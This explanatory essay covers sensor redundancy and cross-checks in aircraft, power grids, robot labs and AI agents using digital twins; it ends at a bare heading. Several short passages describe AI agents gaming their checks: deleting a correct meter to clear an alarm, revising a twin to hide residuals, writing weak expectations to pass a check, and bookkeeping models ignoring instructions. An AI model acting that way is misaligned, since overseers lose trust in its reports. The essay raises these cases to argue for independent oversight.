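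On that evening's flight to Jakarta, MCAS activated repeatedly until the crew switched off the stabilizer's electric motor. They landed safely and reported several faults, but they didn't mention switching off the motor or the stall warning that had lasted the whole flight. The next morning, a different crew flew the same aircraft as flight 610. The flight recorder logged the 21° difference between the two sensors' readings while the aircraft was still on the runway at 80 knots. MCAS first moved the stabilizer 137 seconds later, when the flaps had fully retracted. Subtracting one reading from the other during those two minutes would have shown that one of the sensors was wrong. The aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

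The bad reading also affected other instruments. Shortly after take-off, the captain's display showed 164 knots and the first officer's 173, and their altimeters soon differed by 230 feet. KNKT traces the speed and altitude alerts to the same vane, so a pilot who treated them as independent would have thought several things had failed. When the first officer asked what altitude the radar display showed, the controller said 900 feet. That was hardly an independent reading, because aircraft transmit their own altitude to controllers. Boeing later revised a checklist to stop crews from transmitting a wrong altitude.

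On 10 March 2019, a second 737 MAX crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* counts four nose-down movements that the crew did not command. The NTSB, the US accident investigator, concluded that a foreign object, most likely a bird, had torn off the sensor's vane.

Investigators disagree about how much the pilots contributed. According to AVweb's *NTSB Challenges Ethiopian Aviation Authority On Max Crash Final Report*, the NTSB considered the crew's handling and the airline's preparation to be causes alongside MCAS, whereas Ethiopia's investigators concentrated on MCAS. The Denpasar crew showed that pilots could recover, but the other two crews who faced the fault on these flights did not, so pilots were an unreliable last line of defence.

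### The alert that most airlines didn't have

Boeing had intended every 737 MAX to compare its two angle-of-attack sensors, though only to inform the pilots. The message "AOA DISAGREE" was supposed to appear when the readings differed by at least 10° for 10 seconds. FlightGlobal (2019) reports that the delivered software showed it only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack indicator, which about 20% of airlines had chosen. Lion Air's aircraft couldn't display the message.

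Boeing's engineers discovered the mistake in 2017, within months of the first deliveries. The company said in a statement carried by ASDNews (2019) that the alert gave "supplemental information only" and had never been considered a safety feature. That argument is reasonable for flight 610, because the pilots already had a stall warning and alerts about speed and altitude, and one more message would not have stopped MCAS.

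The alert would have been much more useful the night before. KNKT found that the faults the Denpasar crew reported could be fixed only by following the maintenance steps for an angle-of-attack disagreement. The aircraft couldn't display the alert, so the crew couldn't report it, and the mechanics in Jakarta had only the symptoms to work from.

### What the FAA required

The FAA grounded the 737 MAX on 13 March 2019 and cleared it to fly again in November 2020, on condition that airlines installed new software and gave their pilots special training. The new software compares the two sensors. If they differ by more than 5.5° for a set time, it switches off MCAS and a related system that adjusts the stabilizer as speed changes, both for the rest of the flight. The 5.5° tolerance allows for mechanical variation in the sensors and ordinary differences in airflow between the two sides of the aircraft.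 The error on flight 610 was nearly four times this tolerance.

The FAA also required limits on what MCAS can do even when it gets a wrong reading:

- It can issue only one command each time the angle rises above the threshold.
- It must stop while the pilots can still control the aircraft with the column alone.
- Each of the two flight computers checks the other's stabilizer commands and can block them.

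The disagreement alert now works on every 737 MAX. Before an aircraft returned to service, its operator had to hold each vane at known angles with a fixture and check the readings. That test would have caught the 21° error without a second sensor, because the fixture's angle is known independently of the sensor.

### Two sensors can't settle a disagreement

If one sensor reads 5° and the other 26°, at least one is wrong, but the comparison doesn't show which. The new software therefore uses neither. Boeing could accept this because the 737 MAX needs MCAS only in manoeuvres that are rare in normal flight. Similarly, an AI agent running a cold store can stop accepting deliveries if its two thermometers read 4°C and 12°C, but it can't safely switch off the cooling.

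When the two sensors differ by no more than the tolerance, the software takes the median of their current readings and its own previous result. Suppose the previous result was 3° and the sensors now read 3° and 8°. The median is 3°, which is correct if the second sensor has jumped for no reason, but wrong if the first is stuck and the true angle has risen to 8°. Including the previous result helps filter out a flickering reading, but it can't identify the faulty sensor. The tolerance limits the error from choosing the wrong reading to 5.5°.

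If a computer detects an electrical fault in one sensor, MCAS continues with the other, so an aircraft can still rely on a single sensor. The FAA considers a second failure on the same flight extremely improbable, and the limits on MCAS would contain the damage. Those limits are the better safeguard because they work whether or not anyone notices that the remaining sensor is wrong.

### Three sensors and a vote

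With a third sensor, software can usually reject a faulty reading. If two sensors read 5° and one reads 26°, the software uses 5°. Engineers call this *two-out-of-three voting*. It is a form of *redundancy*, which means taking more measurements of a quantity than are needed to know it, so that they can be compared.

Suppose each sensor has a 0.001 chance of failing on a flight (an invented figure). If the failures are independent, the chance that at least two of three sensors fail is

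3 × 0.001² × 0.999 + 0.001³ ≈ 0.000003,

or 3 in a million. A single sensor fails on 1,000 flights in a million, so voting looks more than 300 times as safe.

Now suppose that 5% of each sensor's failures are common-cause failures that disable all the sensors at once. These happen on 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005 of flights, or 50 in a million. They swamp the 3 in a million, and extra sensors of the same kind don't reduce them:

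| Design | Majority fails separately, per million flights | Common-cause failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three sensors, no common causes | 3.0 | 0 | 3 |
| Three sensors, 5% common-cause | 2.7 | 50 | 53 |
| Five sensors, 5% common-cause | 0.01 | 50 | 50 |
| Three sensors, 1% common-cause | 2.9 | 10 | 13 |

Adding two sensors lowers the total from 53 to 50, while instead reducing the common-cause share from 5% to 1% lowers it to 13. The same arithmetic applies to three copies of one AI model that vote on whether a delivery is complete.

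The table understates the relative danger of common-cause failures because it treats all failures as equally misleading. Two vanes that fail separately usually stick at different angles, so no two of the three readings match and the software can detect the fault. If failed vanes stuck at random within a 40° range and the software required two readings to agree within 1°, two failed vanes would agree only about 5% of the time. That would reduce the 3 misleading flights in a million to about 0.15. Vanes that freeze at the same moment are much more likely to agree.

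### The A320 near Perpignan

On 27 November 2008, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors failed in flight on a leased A320 that XL Airways Germany was about to return to Air New Zealand. Three days earlier, workers at Perpignan had rinsed dust off the aircraft without covering the sensors, and water had got into those two. The Flight Safety Foundation explains that the vanes are heated but the insides of their housings aren't. At about 32,000 feet the water froze, and both vanes stuck at an angle that was right for cruising.

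Albright quotes the investigation's finding that the two readings froze at 4.2° and 3.8°. The monitoring system gave the crew no warning because both vanes had stuck at nearly the same time and angle.

The crew were checking the aircraft's systems before the handover. According to *Information Sheet I* from the BEA, the French accident investigator, they shortened the flight because they couldn't carry out the programme in general airspace. One of the checks was of the software that prevents an A320 from stalling. The altitude for this check in Airbus's manual is 14,000 feet, but the crew began it at about 4,000 feet.

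They slowed down and waited for the protection to activate. The true angle of attack rose, but the two frozen readings stayed near 4°, so the protection did not activate. The third sensor was working and set off the stall warning at 99 knots. By then the automatic trim had turned the stabilizer fully nose-up. The captain applied full power, which pushed the nose up further, and nobody responded to a message to adjust the trim by hand. The recordings stopped 62 seconds after the first warning, and all seven people on board died.

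The correct reading could trigger the warning, but it didn't activate the protection. BFU's *Interim Report* (2015), from the German investigation of a later incident on the closely related A321, explains that the computers reject any sensor whose reading is too far from the average of all three. As long as sensors 1 and 2 both pass, the computers use only those two for the protection. Suppose two vanes are frozen at 4° and the true angle is 16°. The average is 8°, which is 4° from the frozen readings and 8° from the correct one, so the correct sensor is the first to be rejected.

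### The same fault in the opposite direction

The A321 was climbing out of Bilbao on 5 November 2014 with 109 people on board when two of its vanes froze at about 4.5°. The angle that triggers the protection falls as the aircraft flies faster. Once it had fallen to 4.2°, the frozen readings were above it and activated the protection unnecessarily. At Perpignan, frozen vanes had kept the protection from activating when it was needed.

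When the co-pilot disengaged the autopilot, the software pushed the nose down, and the aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet per minute. The captain pulled his stick all the way back and levelled off at about 27,000 feet. About a minute after the protection activated, the computers rejected the third sensor, which was the only one giving correct readings.

The technicians on the ground and the crew also first trusted the two sensors that agreed. At the technicians' suggestion, the crew switched off the unit connected to the third sensor. It made no difference, so they switched it back on. The technicians then looked at the angle readings and suspected that the other two vanes were frozen. Switching off one of the units connected to those vanes ended the problem, 55 minutes after it had begun.

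A working vane moves whenever the aircraft changes speed or pitch, but the two frozen vanes stayed at the same value for about an hour and a half. A vote among the sensors doesn't take this into account. Software that checks whether a reading changes when it should could have flagged both sensors from their own records.

Angle-of-attack sensors have had other common-cause failures. The European regulator EASA (2012) describes an A330 on which all of these sensors became blocked during a climb, so no vote among them could have produced a correct reading. EASA suspected the cone-shaped plates fitted to the sensors, and airlines later had to replace such plates with flat ones on the A320 family.

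### Different kinds of instrument

The A320 near Perpignan did have a check that could reveal the fault in its frozen vanes. One computer estimated the aircraft's weight from its angle of attack, and another subtracted the fuel burned from the take-off weight. When the two estimates diverged, a message to check the weight appeared on a cockpit screen, but the crew didn't notice it. The check worked because ice on the vanes didn't affect the second estimate.

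The crew could also have used the minimum speeds that the check programme listed for each weight. They couldn't rely on the limits on their displays, because the computers calculated those from the frozen readings and the limits fell as the aircraft slowed. If the crew had read out the right minimum beforehand, they would have known to stop slowing down at 107 knots, which the aircraft reached seven seconds before the stall warning. The A321 crew made a similar check when they confirmed their airspeed from a table of the pitch and engine power that should produce it.

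In terms of the earlier arithmetic, using different kinds of instruments lowers the share of failures that have a common cause. Water, a badly designed plate or a repair shop's mistake can affect every vane of one type, but is unlikely to throw off a vane and a fuel record by matching amounts. The instruments also need separate sources of data. The speed and altitude displays on flight 610 looked like separate instruments but depended on the same vane. A model's prediction can sometimes replace a second sensor if it doesn't use the suspect reading as an input.

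### The costs of redundancy

Extra sensors add weight and need maintenance, which can introduce new faults. The 21° error on Lion Air's aircraft came from a replacement sensor. Redundancy also makes shutdowns more frequent. If each sensor fails on one flight in 1,000, a system with one sensor gets a wrong reading on 1,000 flights in a million. A system that compares two sensors switches off on about 2,000, and both sensors fail together on about one if their failures are independent. That trade is good for MCAS, because the aircraft can fly without it, but bad for a system that the aircraft needs to fly.

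Equipment that works properly can also produce conflicting data. During test flights of the new 737 MAX software, a warning light came on because the two flight computers were using slightly different inputs, and Boeing had to revise the software.

Every alert also takes up a pilot's attention. KNKT lists the multiple alerts on flight 610 among the things that made the aircraft hard to control, along with the repeated MCAS commands and the radio calls. After the crashes, the NTSB recommended tools that would show pilots more clearly which failure matters most. The redesigned MCAS avoids much of this problem by switching itself off when the sensors disagree. A light then comes on, but the pilots don't have to respond.

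Makers of self-driving cars have weighed these drawbacks differently. Waymo combines cameras with radar and with lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. Low sun can dazzle several cameras at once, but it doesn't affect radar. Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021 and relies mainly on cameras. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, argued in 2025 that extra types of sensor make a car less safe, because the software has to choose between them when they disagree. This is a real difficulty, but removing the radar also removes the disagreement that would have revealed the cameras' mistakes. A car can also respond to an unresolved disagreement by slowing down or pulling over, so a false alarm does far less harm than it would in an aircraft, which has to keep flying.

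## Power grids, robots and the use of a digital twin

An engineer who doubts a sensor can compare its reading with another sensor's, or with a calculation of what it should read. Grid operators have relied on such calculations for decades, and developers now build them into AI agents that control robots and simulated chemical plants. The model behind the calculation is often a digital twin. The National Academies' *The Digital Twin Landscape* (2024) defines a digital twin as a virtual representation of a particular system that takes in new data from the system, predicts its behaviour and informs decisions about it. A digital twin of a pump, for example, follows one particular pump through its working life, rather than simulating a typical one, and helps its owner decide when to service it.

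Software can use a digital twin as a check by calculating what each instrument should read and comparing that with the actual reading. Voting among sensors requires several instruments that measure the same quantity, but a twin can also compare instruments that measure different quantities, as long as a physical law connects them.

### Three meters at a junction

Suppose water enters a junction through one pipe and leaves through two. The model is a single equation: because no water collects at the junction, the inflow must equal the sum of the outflows. Each pipe has a meter with a standard error of 1 litre per second. The inflow meter reads 100 litres per second, and the outflow meters read 60 and 43. The measured outflows add up to 3 more than the measured inflow, so the readings can't all be exactly right.

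*Least squares* finds the flows that satisfy the equation and stay as close as possible to the readings, judged by the sum of the squared adjustments. Since the three meters are equally good, each absorbs a third of the gap. The inflow rises by 1 and both outflows fall by 1:

101 = 59 + 42.

The size of the adjustments can be used to test whether the meters have only their ordinary random errors. Dividing each adjustment by its meter's standard error, squaring the results and adding them gives a *chi-square* value, here 1² + 1² + 1² = 3. If the errors are only the ordinary ones, the value exceeds 3.84 in 5% of cases. Since 3 is below this threshold, there is no alarm. A reprocessing plant's material balance works the same way, except that least squares also divides the gap among the instruments.

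If the errors are random, the adjusted flows are more accurate than the readings, with a standard error of 0.82 instead of 1, because each is calculated from all three readings. But if the true flows are 100, 60 and 40, and only the third meter is wrong, the adjustment makes the two correct readings less accurate.

If the third meter reads 46 instead of 43, the gap is 6, least squares gives 102, 58 and 44, and the chi-square value is 2² + 2² + 2² = 12. This sets off the alarm, but all three adjustments are the same size. An inflow meter that reads 6 too low and an outflow meter that reads 6 too high would explain the gap equally well, and one equation is not enough to tell which meter is wrong.

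Deleting any one of the three meters clears the alarm, because the other two then determine the missing flow and no third reading is left to contradict them. An agent told to clear the alarm could therefore delete a correct meter as easily as the faulty one, and the remaining data would still look consistent.

A fourth meter, further along the second outflow pipe, can identify the fault. Say it reads 40. With all four meters the chi-square value is 21.6, well above the threshold of 5.99 that applies when there are two spare measurements. Leaving out each meter in turn gives these results:

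| Meter left out | Chi-square value of the other three (threshold 3.84) |
|---|---|
| Inflow, 100 | 18 |
| First outflow, 60 | 18 |
| Second outflow, 46 | 0 |
| Second outflow, new meter, 40 | 12 |

The conflict disappears only if the 46 is left out. Concluding that the 46 is wrong assumes that only one meter is faulty. But the meters would give the same four readings if the true flows were 106, 60 and 46 and the inflow meter and the new meter both read 6 too low because a workshop had calibrated them on the same faulty rig. The calculation would then reject the one correct meter on the second outflow pipe, much as the A320's computers could reject the only vane that hadn't frozen.

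### Estimating the state of a grid

A transmission grid involves thousands of such equations. Its *state* is the voltage at every bus, a point where lines meet, including the timing of the voltage wave relative to other buses. Once the state is known, the network model gives the power flow on every line. Operators don't have a meter for everything, so a program called a *state estimator* searches for the state that best fits the readings they do have. It looks for the state x that makes this sum as small as possible:

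J(x) = Σ (zᵢ − hᵢ(x))² ÷ σᵢ².

Here zᵢ is a reading, hᵢ(x) is what the model predicts for that reading if the state is x, and σᵢ is the instrument's standard error. This method is called *weighted least squares*. Dividing by σᵢ² gives a meter with a standard error of 2 a quarter of the weight of a meter with a standard error of 1. If the inflow meter in the first example had a standard error of 2, its reading would be adjusted by 2 litres of the 3-litre discrepancy, and the flows would come out as 102, 59.5 and 42.5. So whoever sets the standard errors influences which instrument appears to be wrong.

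The equations for power flow are usually nonlinear, so the program starts from a guess and refines it repeatedly until the changes become negligible. If the readings conflict badly with the model, this process may never reach an answer.

When it does settle, the final value of J serves the same purpose as the 3 and the 12 at the junction. For m readings and n unknown quantities, the program compares J with a chi-square threshold for m − n spare measurements. If J is too large, the program divides each residual by its expected standard error and flags the reading with the largest result. In the four-meter example, the results are 4.6 for the reading of 46, 3.1 for the 40 and 1.9 for the other two. The program can then drop the flagged reading and solve again.

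An error leaves no residual if it is in a *critical measurement*, a reading without which the program could not calculate part of the state. Suppose the second outflow of 42 litres per second splits between two customers and only one of them has a meter. The meter reads 25, so the program assigns the other 17 to the customer without a meter. If the meter develops a fault and reads 35, the program assigns 7 instead. The meter's residual is zero in both cases, and would be for an error of any size, because no other reading can be used to check it.

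A meter in a power grid is critical if the remaining meters can't determine every flow without it. More careful statistics can't reveal an error in its reading, so only another instrument can check it. Engineers can find critical meters before the first reading arrives by working out whether the rest would be enough if each one were removed, since the answer depends on the layout of the network and the meters. An agent's report can also contain figures that only another instrument could check, such as an overnight temperature that a single thermometer recorded.

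### Wrong line data on 14 August 2003

A blackout that began shortly after 4 p.m. on 14 August 2003 affected about 50 million people in the north-eastern and midwestern United States and Ontario. *Causes of the August 14th Blackout in the United States and Canada* (2003), the interim report of the official investigation, estimates the affected load at 61,800 megawatts. Some parts of the United States had no power for two days.

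The first critical failures were on the lines of FirstEnergy, a utility in northern Ohio. The Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO) was the regional body responsible for monitoring FirstEnergy's part of the grid. MISO's state estimator normally ran every five minutes. A second program used the estimated state to calculate what would happen if one more line or power plant failed, which is known as *contingency analysis*. MISO still regarded both tools as under development.

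At about 12:15 the estimator produced a solution with an unacceptably large mismatch. A 230-kilovolt line was out of service, but MISO's model still showed it in service because nobody had yet set up the automatic link for that line's status. An analyst corrected the status and had a good solution by 13:00. While looking for the problem, he had switched off the trigger that ran the estimator every five minutes, and he forgot to switch it back on before going to lunch.

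Someone noticed at about 14:40 and restored the trigger, but the estimator failed again. A different line, Stuart–Atlanta, had touched a tree at 14:02 and shut down. It was in a neighbouring coordinator's region, and its status wasn't automatically linked to MISO's model either. At 15:09 an engineer told MISO's operator that this line seemed to be the problem, but the operator mistakenly replied that it was in service. The engineer kept trying to solve the model with the line switched on until about 15:29, when the operator phoned the neighbouring coordinator and learned that it was out. Contingency analysis worked again at 15:41, and both tools were back in full automatic operation at 16:04, about two minutes before the blackout began to spread.

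Both times, large residuals correctly showed that the model and the grid disagreed. The meters were right and the model was wrong, although bad-data tests usually lead operators to suspect the meters. The neighbouring coordinator's record of its own line provided an independent check, and getting it took one phone call. The forgotten trigger caused a longer delay than either wrong line status. No automatic estimates ran for about an hour and a half, and the program could not raise an alarm because it wasn't running.

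FirstEnergy had a similar problem. Its alarm software stopped working shortly after 14:14, and nobody in the control room realised for over an hour. Some pens on the paper charts kept drawing the last valid value as a flat line, and there is no sign that any operator noticed. When a neighbouring utility phoned at 14:32 about a line that had briefly shut down, FirstEnergy had no alarm for it, and its operator dismissed the information.

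Between 15:05 and 15:41, FirstEnergy lost three 345-kilovolt lines. Investigators found in simulations that after the first loss, some further failures would have overloaded other lines beyond their emergency limits. With a working estimator, MISO might have had about half an hour's warning before the third line failed, but it would still have had to persuade FirstEnergy to act. Relying on a simpler monitoring tool, MISO phoned FirstEnergy at 15:36 to discuss what would happen if one particular line failed, but that line had failed four minutes earlier.

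Even an accurate model of the grid's electrical equipment would have missed the immediate cause, because it wouldn't have included the height of the trees. The three lines shut down because they touched overgrown trees. They were carrying 44%, 88% and 93% of their emergency ratings at the time, so none of them was overloaded. People who flew over FirstEnergy's lines in 2001 and 2002 had recorded many trees that needed trimming.

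### A robot that compares each movement with a prediction

An AI agent can use a twin in the same way, by predicting the result of an action and comparing the prediction with measurements. *D-World* (Wen and Wang, 2026) tested this on a two-armed robot at Geek+, a maker of warehouse robots. Its two AI agents run on the same language model. The perception agent uses camera images to write a simulation of the scene that specifies each object's size, position and friction. The planning agent tries out movements in this twin, chooses a short series of them, called a chunk, and predicts the result.

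Ordinary software stands between the agents and the robot and applies four checks:

- Before a chunk runs, the software simulates it from the robot's measured position. It refuses the chunk if the movement exceeds the robot's limits or the stated expectations don't come true in the twin.
- During the movement, it compares the position of each gripper with the prediction. A difference of 3 cm raises an alert, and a difference of 10 cm stops the robot.
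- Afterwards, the robot may go straight on to the next planned chunk only if its position, angle and grip agree with the prediction, the measurable expectations held, and no object's depth residual has grown beyond its tolerance. Otherwise the planning agent has to study the new evidence and plan again.
- When the planning agent declares the task finished, the robot's cameras take new images, and the perception agent must confirm success from those.

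A failed attempt to pick up a slice of bread shows how the twin changes. The robot closed its gripper and lifted. In the twin the slice rose with the gripper, but the real slice stayed in its rack. Measured and predicted depth differed by 201 mm. The planning agent proposed that the slice was 12 mm thick instead of 20 mm. The software replayed the recorded movement in the revised twin, and the simulated slice slipped out of the gripper as the real one had. The difference in depth fell to 11 mm, and the difference in gripper closure fell from 0.076 to 0.035 on a scale from 0 (open) to 1 (closed).

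The software accepts such a revision only if no residual it can compare gets worse by more than the tolerance in the replay. It had rejected an earlier proposal for the bread's thickness under this rule. In another case, raising the support inside the toaster slot by 2 cm reduced the bread's depth residual from 22.4 to 1.5 mm. Both times, the robot could continue without rebuilding the whole scene.

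Rebuilding is slow. In a task with a towel that took about an hour, each reconstruction of the scene took about 20 minutes, a call to the planning agent took 3 to 6 minutes, and each chunk of movement took seconds. Wen and Wang use such times to work out when a robot should make a cautious test movement first. If the test itself is safe and guarantees success afterwards, it saves time on average when the chance of succeeding without it is below

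1 − (cost of the test ÷ cost of a failure).

Suppose a failure wastes 30 minutes and a test takes 5. The test is worthwhile if the chance of success is below 83%. If the robot must spend another 20 minutes rebuilding the scene to use the result, the test is worthwhile only below 17%, so the robot should usually attempt the task without testing. A slow check may therefore go unused even when it would be informative.

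These experiments show that the method can work, but not how often. They cover two tasks, and Wen and Wang have yet to compare the system with one that rebuilds the scene every time or with a trained robot policy. At a distance of half a metre, the tolerance for depth is at least 10 mm, so a residual of 1.5 mm doesn't mean the twin is accurate to 1.5 mm. A bread thickness of 12 mm makes the twin agree with the measurements, but a thicker, softer slice might have let the gripper close just as far. Measuring the slice with a ruler would have distinguished the two explanations. The agent kept its first guess for the bread's friction, because this movement gave the same residuals whatever the friction was.

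The fresh images at the end prevent the agents from declaring success based on an old or simulated observation. They are only partly independent, though, because they come from the robot's own cameras and are interpreted by the same language model that planned the task. The planning agent also writes the expectations that its chunks have to meet. If it expects only that the gripper will rise, it can pass the pre-movement check even if the bread is still in the rack. A person could prevent this by writing the important expectations in advance, such as the bread being in the slot and the lever being down.

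### Simulating an action before taking it

In a chemical plant, measuring the result of a bad command may come too late. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) tested ways of checking an agent's commands before they reach the equipment. The plant, which makes acetone, is itself simulated and has 20 fault scenarios, with problems such as failed pumps and a restricted valve. Without an agent, the plant stopped in 18 scenarios and lost $399,000 at the assumed prices.

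The agent can propose up to three commands at a time, for example to start a spare pump and reduce the feed. In one set-up, a digital twin simulates the next 30 minutes from the plant's current condition, once with the commands and once without. The software sends the commands if the twin returns to normal operation with them, or at least does better than without them.

Vyas and Mercangöz compared the twin with three other kinds of check: a second call to the same language model, used as a judge; a set of fixed rules about evidence and authority; and those rules combined with a simulation. With three of the four language models, agents whose commands went through a check had 5 to 8 stops and recovered $209,000 to $265,000 of the loss. The fourth and smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, had 13 stops without any check, 7 with the fixed rules and 15 with the language-model judge. The judge clearly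 didn't help, but two extra stops in 20 scenarios are too few to prove that it did harm. In four scenarios with a loss of cooling, no single command that Vyas and Mercangöz evaluated could have saved the plant.

A twin of a real plant would probably produce worse results than these. The twin was an exact copy of the simulated plant, with the same equations, current state and active faults, so it contained information no real operator would have. Simulated time also stopped while the agent was deciding.

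One of the faults shows why the exact copy matters. The reactor normally runs at 3.0 bar, and the fault makes its pressure sensor read 1.2 bar too low. The controller then lets the true pressure rise toward 4.2 bar, where the sensor would read 3.0 again. A protective system that acts on the true pressure steps in at 4.0 bar. A twin that took its starting pressure from the faulty sensor would predict a steady 3.0 bar and no danger. Vyas and Mercangöz avoid this by giving the twin and the protective system the true values. In a real plant, both would need a sensor that doesn't share the fault.

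Rafy (2026), in *TwinGridShield*, measured how quickly this kind of check gets worse when the model is wrong. Software simulates each proposed action on a small test grid with 14 buses and releases it only if every line and generator stays within its limits. When the same model also decided which actions were truly unsafe, the check released none of them. Rafy then made the real grid differ from the twin:

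| Size of the error | Unsafe actions released, random errors in loads | Unsafe actions released, all real line ratings lower than modelled |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 1.9% | 10.2% |
| 10% | 4.0% | 16.9% |
| 20% | 5.6% | 30.1% |

Random errors in the loads partly cancel out, because some are too high and others too low. If every rating is too high, the errors don't cancel, so they do much more damage. This can happen on real grids. FirstEnergy had calculated the emergency ratings of many of its lines by assuming a cooling wind of 1.9 metres per second, but on the afternoon of the blackout, the wind in parts of the Akron area was at most 0.6 metres per second. Operators can protect themselves by assuming lower ratings, but the check will then refuse some safe actions.

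The zero in the first row is therefore weak evidence. It shows that the software applied its rules correctly. The National Academies would call this verification, which means checking whether a program solves its equations properly. Comparing a twin with a copy of itself can't show how well the equations represent the real system for the purpose at hand, which is what validation requires.

Some developers also don't let the language model generate figures. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (2026) proposes that a conventional solver should produce every figure a control-room operator sees, and that the model may suggest an action but a person must decide. This prevents the model from inventing figures, but it wouldn't have helped MISO, whose conventional software had the wrong status for two lines.

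### What a simulation can't confirm

A simulation run beforehand predicts what will happen if the equipment carries out the command, but it can't confirm that the equipment did. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) describes GridDebugAgent, which repeatedly changes a simulated network and recalculates the power flow until every voltage and line is within its limits. This is a sound way to find a repair, but if an operator then applied the repair to a real grid and a switch jammed, the simulation would still show everything within limits. Only new readings from the grid would reveal the failure.

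The two checks also happen at different times. According to *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026), the simulation runs once before the action, whereas monitoring continuously evaluates what the plant does afterwards. An operator can combine them by saving the prediction and comparing it with the readings as they arrive, since a reading caused by a fault might otherwise look normal. If the twin predicts that starting a spare pump will raise the flow from 60 to 100 litres per second within two minutes and the meter still reads 60 after five, the pump hasn't started, the pipe is blocked or the meter is wrong.

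The saved prediction, like the dock scale's records, has to stay out of the agent's reach. D-World's software handles this fairly well. It stores a record of every round, including the twin, the decision and the measured response, so a person can later see which version of the twin the agent used.

### Drift and recalibration

A twin becomes less accurate as the real system changes. Pumps wear out, pipes clog and people move things. The agent can also cause the change. Quartey (2026), in *Scaling Trusted Autonomy*, points out that when a robot uses its map to move an object, the map becomes out of date. Quartey's system updates the affected part of the scene before planning the next task. The National Academies note that changes in the physical system, its sensors or the decisions people base on the twin can all make earlier validation obsolete, so engineers may need to validate the twin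 continually.

Updating the twin from the sensors can destroy its value as a check on them. Suppose a twin predicts a pump's flow from its speed. The true flow stays at 100 litres per second, but the flow meter drifts upwards by 1 litre per second each month. An engineer sets an alarm to sound if the meter and the twin differ by more than 2 litres per second, and refits the twin to the meter at the end of every month. The difference reaches only 1 each month, so the alarm never sounds. After a year the meter reads 112, and the twin agrees with it almost exactly.

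If the engineer had not refitted the twin, the residual would have reached 3 in the third month and set off the alarm. But a real change in the pump can also set off the alarm, and the residual alone doesn't show whether the pump or the meter is responsible. The twin's settings can help distinguish them. By December, the pump in the refitted twin delivers 12% more water at the same speed than it did in January. Pumps don't normally improve with age, so an engineer who reviewed the settings as well as the residuals would have good reason to test the meter.

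An agent that revises its own twin needs closer supervision than the engineer, because changing the twin may be the easiest way for it to make a residual disappear. Wen and Wang instruct their perception agent to base corrections to the scene on the images, and not to move an object just to pass the physics check. This is sensible, but the bookkeeping models in AccountingBench had a similar instruction and eventually ignored it. The replay test is a stronger safeguard because ordinary software applies it, but it can reject a revision only on the evidence of the latest chunk. If the revision fits earlier chunks worse, the software reports this to the planning agent but doesn't block the change. Each revision in a series could therefore pass while the twin gradually moves away from older measurements that were correct.

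An engineer can preserve some independence by keeping an instrument out of the fitting. At the junction with four meters, the engineer could fit the twin to the inflow of 100 and the first outflow of 60. The twin then predicts 40 for the second outflow without using either meter on that pipe, so the prediction is a fair check on both. Refitting the twin to agree with those meters would remove that independence.

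Recalibration needs a reference from outside the loop. Someone could check whether the second outflow is 40 or 46 litres per second by diverting it into an empty tank for one minute and weighing the water. The tank would gain about 2,400 kg at 40 litres per second and about 2,760 kg at 46. The engineer can then correct the faulty meter before refitting the twin, since refitting first would build the meter's error into the twin.

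## A robot laboratory and the dispute over its 41 compounds

Unlike the weight of a tank of water, an X-ray measurement of a powder takes considerable interpretation, so an automated system can measure correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) reported that a robot laboratory had made 41 new compounds in 17 days. Chemists who re-examined the X-ray data concluded that none of the compounds was new. In January 2026 *Nature* published a correction that lowered the count to 36 and changed "novel" in the title to "inorganic".

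### How the A-Lab worked

The laboratory, called the A-Lab, is at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California and makes powders such as oxides and phosphates. Its software was a set of specialised programs, unlike today's general-purpose agents. The researchers chose targets from the Materials Project, a database of calculated crystal structures. They looked for compounds that should be stable in air and that were missing from a standard database of experimentally determined structures. For each target, the system then followed these steps:

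1. One model, trained on recipes from more than 24,000 publications, proposed up to five sets of ingredients by looking for similar known materials. Another model proposed a temperature.
2. Robots weighed and mixed the powders, then heated them in one of four furnaces, with four hours at the highest temperature.
3. A robot ground the product and put it in an X-ray instrument for an eight-minute scan.
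4. A neural network identified the substances in the powder, and a fitting program estimated how much of each there was.
5. If the target made up less than half of the sample, a search program chose new ingredients or temperatures based on the reactions seen so far.

The search program found a better recipe for a calcium iron phosphate. The first recipes had stalled at two intermediate compounds that would release little energy by reacting further. The program found ingredients that formed a different intermediate, and the yield rose to 75%. In total, the A-Lab tried 355 recipes and reported success with 41 of 58 compounds, or 71%. Researchers made two more by reheating samples themselves.

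### What a diffraction pattern shows

The atoms in a crystal form regularly spaced layers. X-rays that reflect off successive layers reinforce each other only at certain angles, which Bragg's law gives:

nλ = 2d sin θ.

Here λ is the wavelength, d is the distance between layers, θ is the angle between the beam and the layers, and n is a whole number. The instrument plots intensity against 2θ, the angle by which the beam turns. The usual copper source emits X-rays with a wavelength of 1.54 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), so layers 4.20 ångströms apart can produce a peak at 21.1°. Peak positions depend on the spacing of the layers, and peak heights depend on which atoms are where. If a powder contains several substances, their patterns overlap.

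In a method called *Rietveld refinement*, software starts from one or more proposed structures, calculates the pattern they should produce and adjusts details such as layer spacing, grain size and the amount of each substance. Like a power grid's state estimator, it tries to make the weighted squares of the residuals as small as possible. A common measure of the remaining misfit is

R = √(Σ wᵢ(yᵢ − cᵢ)² ÷ Σ wᵢyᵢ²),

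where yᵢ is the measured intensity at each angle, cᵢ is the calculated intensity and wᵢ is the weight of that reading. The A-Lab's fitting program had learned by trial and error, with a reward for lowering R. According to Szymanski and colleagues, its training data were eight patterns from samples of a single compound, a lithium manganese oxide.

A low R doesn't prove that the structure is right. A missing peak can rule out a structure, yet it may raise R no more than a slightly wrong peak shape does. Different structures can also produce almost the same pattern.

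### Ordered predictions, disordered powders

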